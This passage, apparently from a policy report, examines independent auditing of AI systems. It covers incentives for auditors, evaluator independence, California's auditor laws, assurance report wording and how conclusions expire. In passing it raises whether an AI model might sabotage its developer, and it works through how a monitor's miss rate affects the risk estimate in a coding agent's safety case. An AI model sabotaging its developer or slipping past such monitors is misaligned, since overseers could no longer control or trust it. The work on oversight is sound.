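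3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced re-checks at a sample of plants under the old system:

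| | Plants chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just below the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings within the limit in audits compared with re-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as over the limit, but 59% of the readings taken in re-checks were over it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors.

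The plants under the new system also cut their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. Honest reports probably had this effect because the regulator was known to act on serious violations.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another. Re-checks alone would be weak if plants could still reward lenient auditors with more work, and random assignment alone would not help if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped.

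The colleges could check a factory audit by measuring the same chimney with the same kind of equipment, but no instrument can show whether an AI model would sabotage its developer. Assigning auditors also doesn't guarantee participation, since roughly 30% of plants submitted no audit report in a given year under either system. But Gujarat already had certification, rotation and penalties, and its auditors still misreported when plants chose and paid them. A law that adds only those safeguards to AI auditing could have the same problem.

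### Fast and cheap SOC 2 reports

American accountants see a similar pressure in the market for SOC 2 reports, which cover a company's controls over customer data. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* warned in February 2026 that dozens of software vendors now sell tools for preparing these examinations, and that some promise results within weeks or hours. Most of the vendors can't sign the reports themselves, so they send clients to accounting firms, often small ones. Some of their marketing mentions thousands of reports a year. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from such a source may be identical except for the client's logo.

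A SOC auditor may depend on the vendor of the client's compliance tools as well as on the client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists contract terms that can threaten the auditor's independence: the vendor may set the examination fee, impose a deadline, charge the auditor for access to evidence, or forbid the auditor to "disparage" the vendor. An AI auditor could face similar terms if a company that sells safety tools also arranged the audits.

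These warnings come from a profession whose members lose work to cheaper competitors, and they include no estimate of how many reports are poor. The vendors reply that their tools make the examinations more efficient and available to more companies. Still, the AICPA took the problem seriously enough to change how accountants review each other's work.

According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA told reviewers in May that checking one SOC 2 engagement per firm is often not enough. If a firm's deadlines look unreasonable, the reviewer may select about five engagements and compare them. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest the firm did not adapt its work to each client. The reviewer can then classify the engagements as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to let an outsider review its completed work.

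A template might look sensible in a single report, so an overseer of AI auditors should also compare each firm's reports on different developers. These reviewers examine the auditor's work, whereas the colleges in Gujarat measured the client's performance again.

### AI evaluators in late 2026

AI evaluators are small compared with the companies they assess. CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff. But in August, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, had grown from eight employees to about 30 and raised $40 million.

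An evaluator can depend on developers without taking their money. METR takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, but NPR reports that it discloses an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies because they give it access to unreleased models and free use of their products. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to keep developers willing to work with them. California Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

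Developers' bargaining power also affects how much work evaluators can do. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days to assess a model called Astra. SecureBio received four and had to narrow its assessment. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. The disclosure gives readers a reason to discount the results but does not make up for the lost time.

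On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House, pledging among other things to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The commitments are voluntary, so a company that breaks them faces no legal penalty under the accord, though it risks its reputation.

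Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already pledged that month to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but thinks pooled or government money should eventually fund evaluators. METR and other nonprofits planned to pay for pilots at Anthropic themselves.

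Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools in large companies. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest. Accenture's evaluators may be honest, but their employer could lose business if they found Anthropic's products unsafe.

In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. The company said they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this account and said that working closely with independent safety organisations was a core part of its safety work. In November, it signed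 agreements with four outside assessors.

The public evidence does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. A company has to protect its secrets, but if employees are afraid to talk, an embedded evaluator will learn less from interviewing them than the terms of access suggest. The contract could help by specifying what staff may tell evaluators and by giving both groups someone outside the company to report interference to.

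### Control over publication

An assessor's right to publish means little if the developer can edit the findings. According to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI reviews assessors' drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information, and never ties payment to the results. The policy is reasonable as written, but readers can't tell from a published report whether a deleted paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

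More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control. They also want developers to give several groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff. A developer would then find it harder to hide a problem by falling out with one evaluator, and readers could compare the groups' findings.

Giving evaluators full editorial control is hard to reconcile with security. If an evaluator finds a reliable way to get weapons instructions from a model, nobody should publish the method. One solution is to let the developer propose cuts while a third party, who can see the full text, decides whether each is justified. The evaluator would also publish the number of cuts and a general reason for each.

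### Finding competent auditors

Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that few people understand both auditing and AI, and that frontier developers worsen the shortage by hiring them away. Miles Brundage, AVERI's founder, proposes mixed teams that might include people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity company, an AI safety nonprofit and a university. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, add expertise in privacy, mental health, bias and physical safety.

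The people who know a developer's systems best have often worked there, which can compromise their independence as auditors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees may hold shares in the company that they can't yet sell. Other experts may hope to work there later. Refusing to hire anyone with such ties would exclude much of the available talent, so auditors may have to assign these people to other developers' audits, or let them explain how the systems work but not vote on the conclusion.

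The groups that write audit standards have interests too. AVERI does not conduct audits, but its funders include the certifier and insurer AIUC and non-executive employees of frontier developers. Readers should know about these donations, though they don't discredit AVERI's proposals.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. Illinois went further in July with a law requiring yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026).

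The laws define a "covered AI audit" as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit might check whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish. It would not normally measure how often a medical chatbot misses emergencies.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the rules for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. An auditor:

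- may not have a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit is allowed;
- may not evaluate its own work;
- may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the client during the previous 12 months;
- must have a team with the necessary skills;
- must give the client a signed report and keep the supporting documents for ten years.

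Individual auditors are also forbidden to seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would have banned them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed this. An auditor can therefore join the client shortly after finishing a favourable report, provided that the two did not negotiate the job before the audit ended.

The agency can investigate complaints, remove auditors from the registry and refer cases to the attorney general. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Auditors must show their registration numbers in advertisements. Some buyers may mistake the number for official approval, although the state must publish a notice that it does not endorse any auditor.

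SB 813 creates an optional higher status, the Independent Verification Organization (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's text of *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and manages conflicts of interest. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result. This rules out the crudest form of influence but does not stop a developer from choosing a different IVO the next year.

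In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit's use of a standard identified under SB 813 is also "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to a law firm's analysis published by Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but a court might treat the audit as a mitigating factor. That would give developers a reason to volunteer for audits. However, a plaintiff's lawyer could also use an audit against a developer that ignored a fault the auditor found.

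Until August, SB 813 would have created a state commission and required California to develop minimum and advanced safety standards. The state must now approve expert auditors and convene working groups to identify standards, but it does not have to decide how safe a system should be. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of the commission and the state-developed standards but still called the remaining framework premature.

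On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to May 2027 and the opening of the registry to 2027. The order also asked experts to consider further measures, including placing IVOs inside frontier companies.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November and recommends mandatory safety standards and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the report also proposes that the state be able to revoke the licences of IVOs that lose their independence or expertise, and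 that it consider assigning auditors to developers itself.

These recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards IVOs, including the Virginia study due on 1 November.

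Making audits mandatory would not by itself make them good. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits that are just for show. The European platform audits partly support both views, because the law guaranteed auditors access, yet many of the audits concentrated on paperwork.

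### The case for licensed private verifiers

IVOs come from a proposal for private regulation. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a version in 2023, and the nonprofit Fathom has since promoted a similar one. Hadfield also advised on California's November report, and Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. As Scholl summarises it, the idea works like this:

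1. The government decides what outcomes AI systems must achieve, such as a maximum level of some risk.
2. It licenses private verifiers, which develop their own ways of testing for those outcomes.
3. Developers that choose to take part must get certification from a verifier of their choice. In return, they receive partial protection from lawsuits.
4. A verifier that fails to secure the outcomes can lose its licence.

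Supporters hope verifiers will compete to find better tests, which could help a field that still lacks reliable ones. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would work out how to measure it. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that government oversight is essential because verifiers that depend on AI companies for revenue may otherwise end up "rubber-stamping stuff". OpenAI and Anthropic both supported California's two laws, which so far require nothing of developers that don't want an audit.

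Scholl objects that verifiers will compete on speed and cost instead. Developers want certificates quickly and cheaply, and their customers may too, because much of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on other people. A verifier that spent an extra month looking for rare dangers would lose clients to one that tested only what the rules required. The threat of losing a licence might not deter lax verifiers. Scholl notes that governments avoid closing large accounting firms because so few are left, and that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000.

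The history of credit ratings and the accountants' concerns about SOC 2 both support his argument. It is weaker if penalties come quickly. A regulator that re-tested a sample of certified systems every few months could catch a careless verifier long before a disaster, at least when the verifier had missed faults that tests can reveal.

Scholl also points out that random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but would remove the competition for clients that is supposed to improve the tests. In Gujarat, auditors did not choose their plants but could still earn more by being accurate, which suggests a partial answer. An AI regulator could similarly pay more, or assign more work, to verifiers that find more real faults.

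To measure this, the regulator needs to know which faults exist. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which an overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. With a developer's help, a regulator could hide a known weakness in a copy of a model and see which verifiers find it. This would reward verifiers for finding planted weaknesses, which may be easier to find than the ones a model already has.

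### Other ways to choose and pay auditors

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contract | Developer | Developer | The developer can shop for a lenient auditor |
| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from an approved list | Developer | Verifiers may compete on speed and cost |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | Developers may influence the fund or stop contributing |
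| State assignment | A public agency | Developer or a central fund, at a set fee | Auditors may have little reason to improve |
| Government testing | Nobody, since officials do the work | Taxpayers | Political pressure and a shortage of specialists |

Koivula and Tlaie want frontier companies to pay into a fund that would select and pay assessors. They suggest 0.05% of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, assessors would rotate between developers, and companies that retaliated against an assessor would face sanctions. Their model is a German association that factory owners founded after a boiler explosion in 1865. The association became the first of the German inspection bodies known as TÜVs.

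That association also insured the boilers, so its members presumably had a financial reason to want strict inspections. AI developers would not bear all the losses from a catastrophe, so they might prefer a fund that chose undemanding assessors. Developers would also still control access to their models unless a law or contract required them to grant it, so a developer that couldn't stop the fund from paying METR could still refuse to show METR its models.

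State assignment of auditors deals more directly with developers shopping for them, and it is the option closest to what worked in Gujarat. The agency would need to set a fee high enough to pay for thorough work. It would also need to match developers with auditors who have the right skills and no conflicts of interest, which may leave only a few auditors to choose from at random.

A public overseer could supervise auditors under any of these arrangements. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of American public companies under a nonprofit body that decides who may audit, investigates firms and imposes fines. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had earned millions from consulting for the company. Congress limited such side work but still let clients choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had asked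 Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but it declined. California's registry gives the state a much smaller role, mostly responding to complaints.

Governments can also test models themselves, as Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already do. Officials don't need to please a developer to keep their salaries, but they may have to please a government that wants its AI industry to grow. Governments also can't match what developers pay specialists. Direct inspection can fail too. Gujarat introduced private auditors in 1996 because its High Court thought the state's inspections were not enforcing the pollution limits.

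Government testers might do more good by repeating a random sample of private audits, as the engineering colleges did, than by trying to test every model. Even if they repeated only one audit in five, no auditor would know in advance which audits would be repeated. The testers would need the same access as the private auditor to the same version of the model, before the developer replaced it.

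## What the report may say and how long it holds

An independent auditor with good evidence can still mislead people by summarising it badly. ISAE 3000 therefore specifies what every assurance report must contain, though it leaves the layout to the auditor. In the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, the main elements are:

- a title that identifies the document as an independent assurance report, and an addressee;
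- the information the auditor examined, the criteria and the level of assurance;
- any significant limits on what the measurement can show, and a warning if the criteria suit only a special purpose;
- the responsibilities of the company and the auditor;
- the standards for assurance, quality control and independence that the auditor followed;
- a summary of the work;
- the conclusion;
- a signature, a date and the auditor's location.

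The auditor must keep the conclusion separate from recommendations and other findings, so that readers don't mistake a suggestion for a reservation. An auditor who issues a badge or other symbol must make the written report readily available with it, for example through a link.

### The four possible conclusions

If a claim is right in all material respects, the auditor gives an unmodified conclusion. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on whether the claim is wrong or the evidence is missing, and on whether the problem is "pervasive". A pervasive problem extends beyond particular parts of the information, affects a substantial proportion of it, or is fundamental to readers' understanding.

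Take the claim that the medical chatbot met its limits for missed emergencies (1%) and false alarms (10%):

| Conclusion | When the auditor gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The claim is right in all material respects | Other doctors regrade the replies and confirm that the chatbot met both limits |
| Qualified | The claim is wrong or lacks evidence, but the problem is not pervasive | The chatbot met the first limit but sent 13% of patients with minor complaints to emergency care |
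| Adverse | The claim is wrong, and the error is pervasive | The chatbot missed 4% of emergencies, and the developer had removed the worst replies from the results |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks evidence, and the gap is pervasive | The developer deleted the transcripts before the auditor could read them |

In a qualified conclusion, the auditor writes that the claim is correct "except for" a stated problem. If the exception in a financial audit concerns the stock in one warehouse, readers can still use the other figures. But a hospital can do little with the conclusion that a chatbot's safeguards work "except for the filter that protects patients' records". An auditor should probably treat such a gap as fundamental and give an adverse conclusion or a disclaimer.

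If the auditor disclaims an opinion because evidence is missing on one point but has found a material error on another, the report must describe both. One missing record does not always justify a disclaimer. If the developer has lost its logs but the hospital kept a copy, the auditor can use the copy.

An auditor can also give an unmodified conclusion when a developer has broken its own policy. Suppose a developer truthfully states that it broke its release policy twice. The auditor would normally give a qualified or adverse conclusion on whether the developer followed the policy. But if the contract calls for a conclusion on the developer's statement, the auditor gives an unmodified conclusion, because the statement is true, and draws attention to the breaches in a separate paragraph. Someone who hears only that the conclusion was unmodified could think the developer had followed its policy.

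### A model conclusion

This is an invented example of what an auditor could write about the hospital's chatbot:

> **Illustration.** We examined the developer's statement of 2 November 2026 about version 3.2 of its medical chatbot, which the hospital uses to tell patients how urgently they need care. The criteria are the limits that the developer and the hospital agreed on 1 September 2026. The developer states that in a test on 1 October 2026, version 3.2 missed no more than 1% of 1,000 simulated emergencies that threatened death or permanent injury, and sent no more than 10% of 1,000 simulated patients with minor complaints to emergency care. It also states that the hospital used this version, with the same instructions, filters and tools, throughout October 2026. We obtained reasonable assurance. In our opinion, the developer's statement is correct in all material respects. The simulated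 patients were adults in the UK who wrote in English. We give no conclusion on children, drug doses, privacy, deliberate attacks or the chatbot's failure rate among real patients. We do not support relying on this conclusion for the chatbot in use after 31 March 2027, or after any earlier date on which anyone changes the model, instructions, filters or tools, the hospital uses the chatbot for other patients or purposes, or a missed emergency leads to death or permanent injury.

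ISAE 3000 requires a date on the report but no expiry conditions, so the last paragraph is an addition.

Suppose the developer now advertises its chatbot as "independently verified as safe". "Verified" suggests certainty, but the auditor gave an opinion that could be wrong. "Safe" implies protection from every kind of harm, including those the auditor excluded, when the audit covered only two error rates in a simulation. The slogan also omits the version, the patients and the date, so a parent might rely on it when asking version 3.3 about a child's fever. An accurate slogan would be "Auditor confirms that version 3.2 met two test limits in October 2026."

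Auditors have some power to stop developers from using slogans that are inconsistent with the assurance report. If such a slogan appears in the same document as the report, the auditor must raise the inconsistency with the developer. If the developer won't correct it, the auditor can describe the inconsistency in the report, withhold the report or contact a regulator. This duty doesn't extend to separate posters or social media posts, so the auditor's contract should limit how the developer may quote the report's conclusion.

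### What readers think an audit promises

Accountants use the term "expectation gap", which dates from 1974, for the difference between what auditors promise and what people think they promise. ACCA, an accountants' body, surveyed 1,000 members of the public in each of 11 countries for *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019). Only 34% picked the correct description of an auditor's role, with results ranging from 25% in the UK to 48% in Greece, and 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their jobs properly.

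The first result may exaggerate the confusion, because the four answers were similar. People got it wrong if they thought an auditor "verifies" that accounts contain no material mistakes, when an auditor only gives an opinion on this. Still, the UK result is no better than random guessing. The second result is more worrying, since accounts can be accurate about a company that is about to fail.

ACCA divides the problem into three gaps: people may misunderstand what auditors do, auditors may fall short of their own standards, and people may want auditors to do more than the standards require. A patient who assumes that the chatbot's auditor tested its advice on drug doses has misunderstood the audit, but may be right to want that advice tested. ACCA warns accountants against using the public's ignorance as an excuse to resist change.

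Readers can also overestimate an audit even after seeing the warnings in the report. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) gave 110 auditors and 117 MBA students a fictional electronics company's statement about its water use. Some received it with a reasonable assurance report and others with a limited assurance report, which included a warning that the auditor had done substantially less work. Participants then rated their confidence that the statement was fair, accurate and complete.

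Under limited assurance, the students, who stood in for ordinary investors, were less confident than under reasonable assurance but still more confident than the auditors (p = 0.040, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the groups didn't really differ). Under reasonable assurance, the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.665).

This is modest evidence from one experiment, and the auditors' confidence isn't necessarily the right benchmark. But Bhaskar and colleagues made participants answer questions about the assurance report correctly before continuing, so people who only skim a report may overestimate it more. That is a concern for AI because "we found no evidence of danger" is the typical conclusion of the least thorough frontier AI audits.

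### Whether standard wording helps

If every auditor chose from the same four conclusions, a hospital could quickly compare two chatbots and spot an "except for" conclusion. Auditors would also find it harder to hide bad news in vague language. ISAE 3000 already warns against imprecise phrases such as "in substantial compliance".

But standard phrases can hide important judgements. The hospital can't tell from "in all material respects" whether the auditor would have tolerated one miscounted emergency or five. Two auditors can also use the same words after very different tests, and EY tested the same duty differently for YouTube and Facebook.

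The best compromise is probably to standardise the conclusions and headings but have auditors explain their main judgements in their own words. ISAE 3000 allows this by letting auditors write longer reports that disclose materiality thresholds and detailed findings. Brundage and colleagues want reports on frontier AI to give the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Another auditor with the same access should be able to repeat the key steps. They suggest giving the company's board the full report and the public a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

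### A standard report for AI systems

Kim and colleagues have designed a standard report as part of their assurance framework. The framework has four parts:

1. A table shows who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life, from the organisation's leaders to the people the system affects.
2. An interview guide contains questions for each of these groups.
3. A rubric grades both the process and its outcomes from 1 ("lagging") to 4 ("industry-leading").
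4. A template, *AI Assurance Report*, has sections for the purpose, scope, ratings, basis for the opinion and recommendations.

The template contains 41 topics, such as data collection and monitoring. Each gets one grade for process and one for outcomes, so the auditor gives 82 grades in all. Simple rules then determine the overall rating:

| Overall rating | When the system gets it |
|---|---|
| 1: inadequate access | The auditor could not grade at least one topic |
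| 2: below baseline expectations | The auditor could grade everything, and the lowest grade is 1 |
| 3: meets the baseline but not best practice | The lowest grade is 2 |
| 4: meets best practice | Every grade is 3 or 4 |

Under these rules, a developer can't use excellent documentation to offset a dangerous gap in monitoring. But a system with one "lagging" grade for poor documentation gets the same overall rating as a system with 82 "lagging" grades. The template reduces this problem by also showing a rating for each stage and a grid of all the grades. The overall opinions in the European platform audits have a similar problem.

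Three of the scale's four ratings describe quality, but a rating of 1 resembles a disclaimer, because it means that the auditor could not see enough. A reader could easily assume that a system rated 1 is worse than one rated 2, though nobody knows whether it is. A system can also get the top rating without a single "industry-leading" grade.

In their two pilots, Kim and colleagues interviewed four employees about the document-tagging tool, which its owner had already withdrawn, and seven people about the housing tool, which was still in testing. They learned that managers had pushed for the tagging tool partly to show that the company was doing something with AI. The tool's designer described it as "building something that no one was asking for". One user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

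These findings are useful, and conventional tests of the models might have missed them. But the team did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documents, so the pilots hardly tested the half of the framework that grades outcomes. Under a strict reading of the rules, both systems might have received a rating of 1. The researchers also applied the framework themselves and did not interview anyone from the affected communities.

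The six outside experts judged the framework from a short presentation and did not use it. Most found it sound, but one thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, which could benefit if demand for AI assurance grows.

### How auditors handle forecasts

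The template gives the date of the review but no date or event after which the rating expires. People usually consult a safety report to decide what to do next. Financial accounts for 2025 describe a finished year, but a hospital choosing a chatbot wants to know how it will behave next year. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor's conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period of the engagement and does not address whether the process will keep working.

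Accountants do examine forecasts, for example when a company applies for a loan. The standard for this work is ISAE 3400, which appears in the IAASB's *Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance, and Related Services* (2022). The IAASB is the international board that also writes ISAE 3000. Under ISAE 3400, the auditor treats three parts of a forecast differently:

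- For the assumptions, the auditor states only whether anything suggests that they are an unreasonable basis for the forecast.
- For the preparation, the auditor gives a positive opinion on whether the company based the forecast properly on those assumptions and presented it correctly.
- For the result, the auditor promises nothing, and warns that events will probably differ from the forecast, perhaps materially.

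The auditor also considers how accurate the company's earlier forecasts were. A forecast should not extend beyond the period for which the managers have a reasonable basis for their assumptions. For a new product, that period could be short and broken into weeks or months. If a significant assumption is unreasonable, the auditor must give an adverse opinion or withdraw.

The safety case for the coding agent is already a forecast, because it puts the chance of serious damage over three months at less than 1%. An auditor who followed ISAE 3400 might write:

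> We found nothing to suggest that the developer's assumptions are unreasonable. In our opinion, the developer calculated its forecast correctly from those assumptions. The agent may still cause serious damage, and the true risk may differ materially from the forecast.

To reach this conclusion, the auditor would repeat the developer's calculation and find out which assumptions matter most. The developer estimated the risk at about 0.5%. If the monitor misses 10% of harmful changes instead of 5%, the risk is just under 1%. If the agent also makes ten attempts instead of five, the risk is about 2% and the claim is false. ISAE 3400 requires a company to disclose assumptions that affect the result this much, and if it hasn't, the auditor must modify the opinion or withdraw.

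ISAE 3400 is a good model for separating what an auditor can check from what nobody can know yet, but it suits profit forecasts better than estimates of rare disasters. A company can compare last year's profit forecast with the actual profit, whereas three months without an accident are almost no evidence of whether the risk was 0.5% or 2%. Accounting also has established rules for preparing a forecast, but there are no equivalent rules for calculating the risk from an AI agent.

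The warning that the forecast may prove wrong is also harder to accept for safety. A lender can charge more interest to cover that risk, but a patient has no similar protection. As in limited assurance, the conclusion on the assumptions is only that the reviewer found nothing wrong, and readers may trust it too much.

### Updates, new tools and new uses

An auditor's conclusion about a past test can remain true indefinitely. If version 3.2 missed nine emergencies on 1 October, that will still be true in ten years, but the result may be useless to the hospital within a week. Several kinds of change can have this effect:

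| Change | Example | What the auditor needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Update | The developer replaces version 3.2 with 3.3 | Repeat the test on version 3.3 |
| New tool | The chatbot can now cancel appointments | Assess new harms, even if the model is the same |
| New use | The hospital offers the chatbot to parents of sick children | Examine a new claim, even if the software is the same |
| New circumstances | A new disease causes unfamiliar symptoms | Check whether the simulated patients still resemble real ones |
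| New evidence | Researchers find a way to extract patients' records | Reconsider any conclusion about privacy |

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who learns of a new fact after signing a report must respond if that fact could have changed the report had it been known at the time. For example, the auditor must respond on learning in December that the developer forged some of October's transcripts. But the auditor has no duty to keep looking for such facts after signing.

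Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse or fall to a lower status when those conditions no longer hold. They would match the timing of reviews to how quickly things change:

- Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year.
- A release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger a separate review.
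- Automated tools would continuously monitor things that can change at any moment, such as the system's settings and behaviour.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no consensus on how large a change to a system should trigger recertification. If every change did, a chatbot with weekly updates would almost never have a valid conclusion, but if only large changes did, small ones could add up. Suppose an update triggers a review only if it raises the miss rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. Ten updates that each add 0.1 points would raise the rate from 0.9% to 1.9% without any review. To prevent this, the auditor should compare each new version with the version in the original audit, not with the one before it.

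A fixed expiry date is a useful backstop because some changes trigger no alert. For example, patients may gradually start asking the chatbot about medicines as well as symptoms, without anyone changing the software or approving a new use.

### Whether monitoring makes the auditor part of the system

Continuous monitoring could compromise the auditor's independence. Suppose the auditor's software raises an alert whenever the advice from the hospital's chatbot gets worse. The developer may come to rely on these alerts and spend less on its own checks. The software is then one of the controls that keep patients safe, and at the next audit the auditor has to judge whether its own software works. If the auditor misses a fault, it also has a reason to play down the harm.

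Two of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted an ongoing partnership in which assurance professionals help developers improve. This could make systems safer, but it would create the same self-review threat as consulting.

Brundage and colleagues would keep auditing separate from consulting, but continuous monitoring needs a more specific split. The developer should run its own monitoring and decide how to respond to alerts. The auditor should test whether that monitoring works, receive an unedited copy of the alerts, and withdraw its conclusion if the conditions for that conclusion no longer hold. If the auditor has to run some of the monitoring, a different firm should assess that part.

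Withdrawing a conclusion puts pressure on a developer, just as refusing to sign a company's accounts puts pressure on the company, but neither makes the auditor responsible for running the business. That separation is less clear if the hospital's contract requires the chatbot to be switched off automatically whenever the auditor withdraws the conclusion. The auditor would then effectively decide when the chatbot is switched off, and might hesitate to withdraw the conclusion over a serious but unconfirmed doubt. The hospital could instead have nurses check all the chatbot's advice while it decides what to do.
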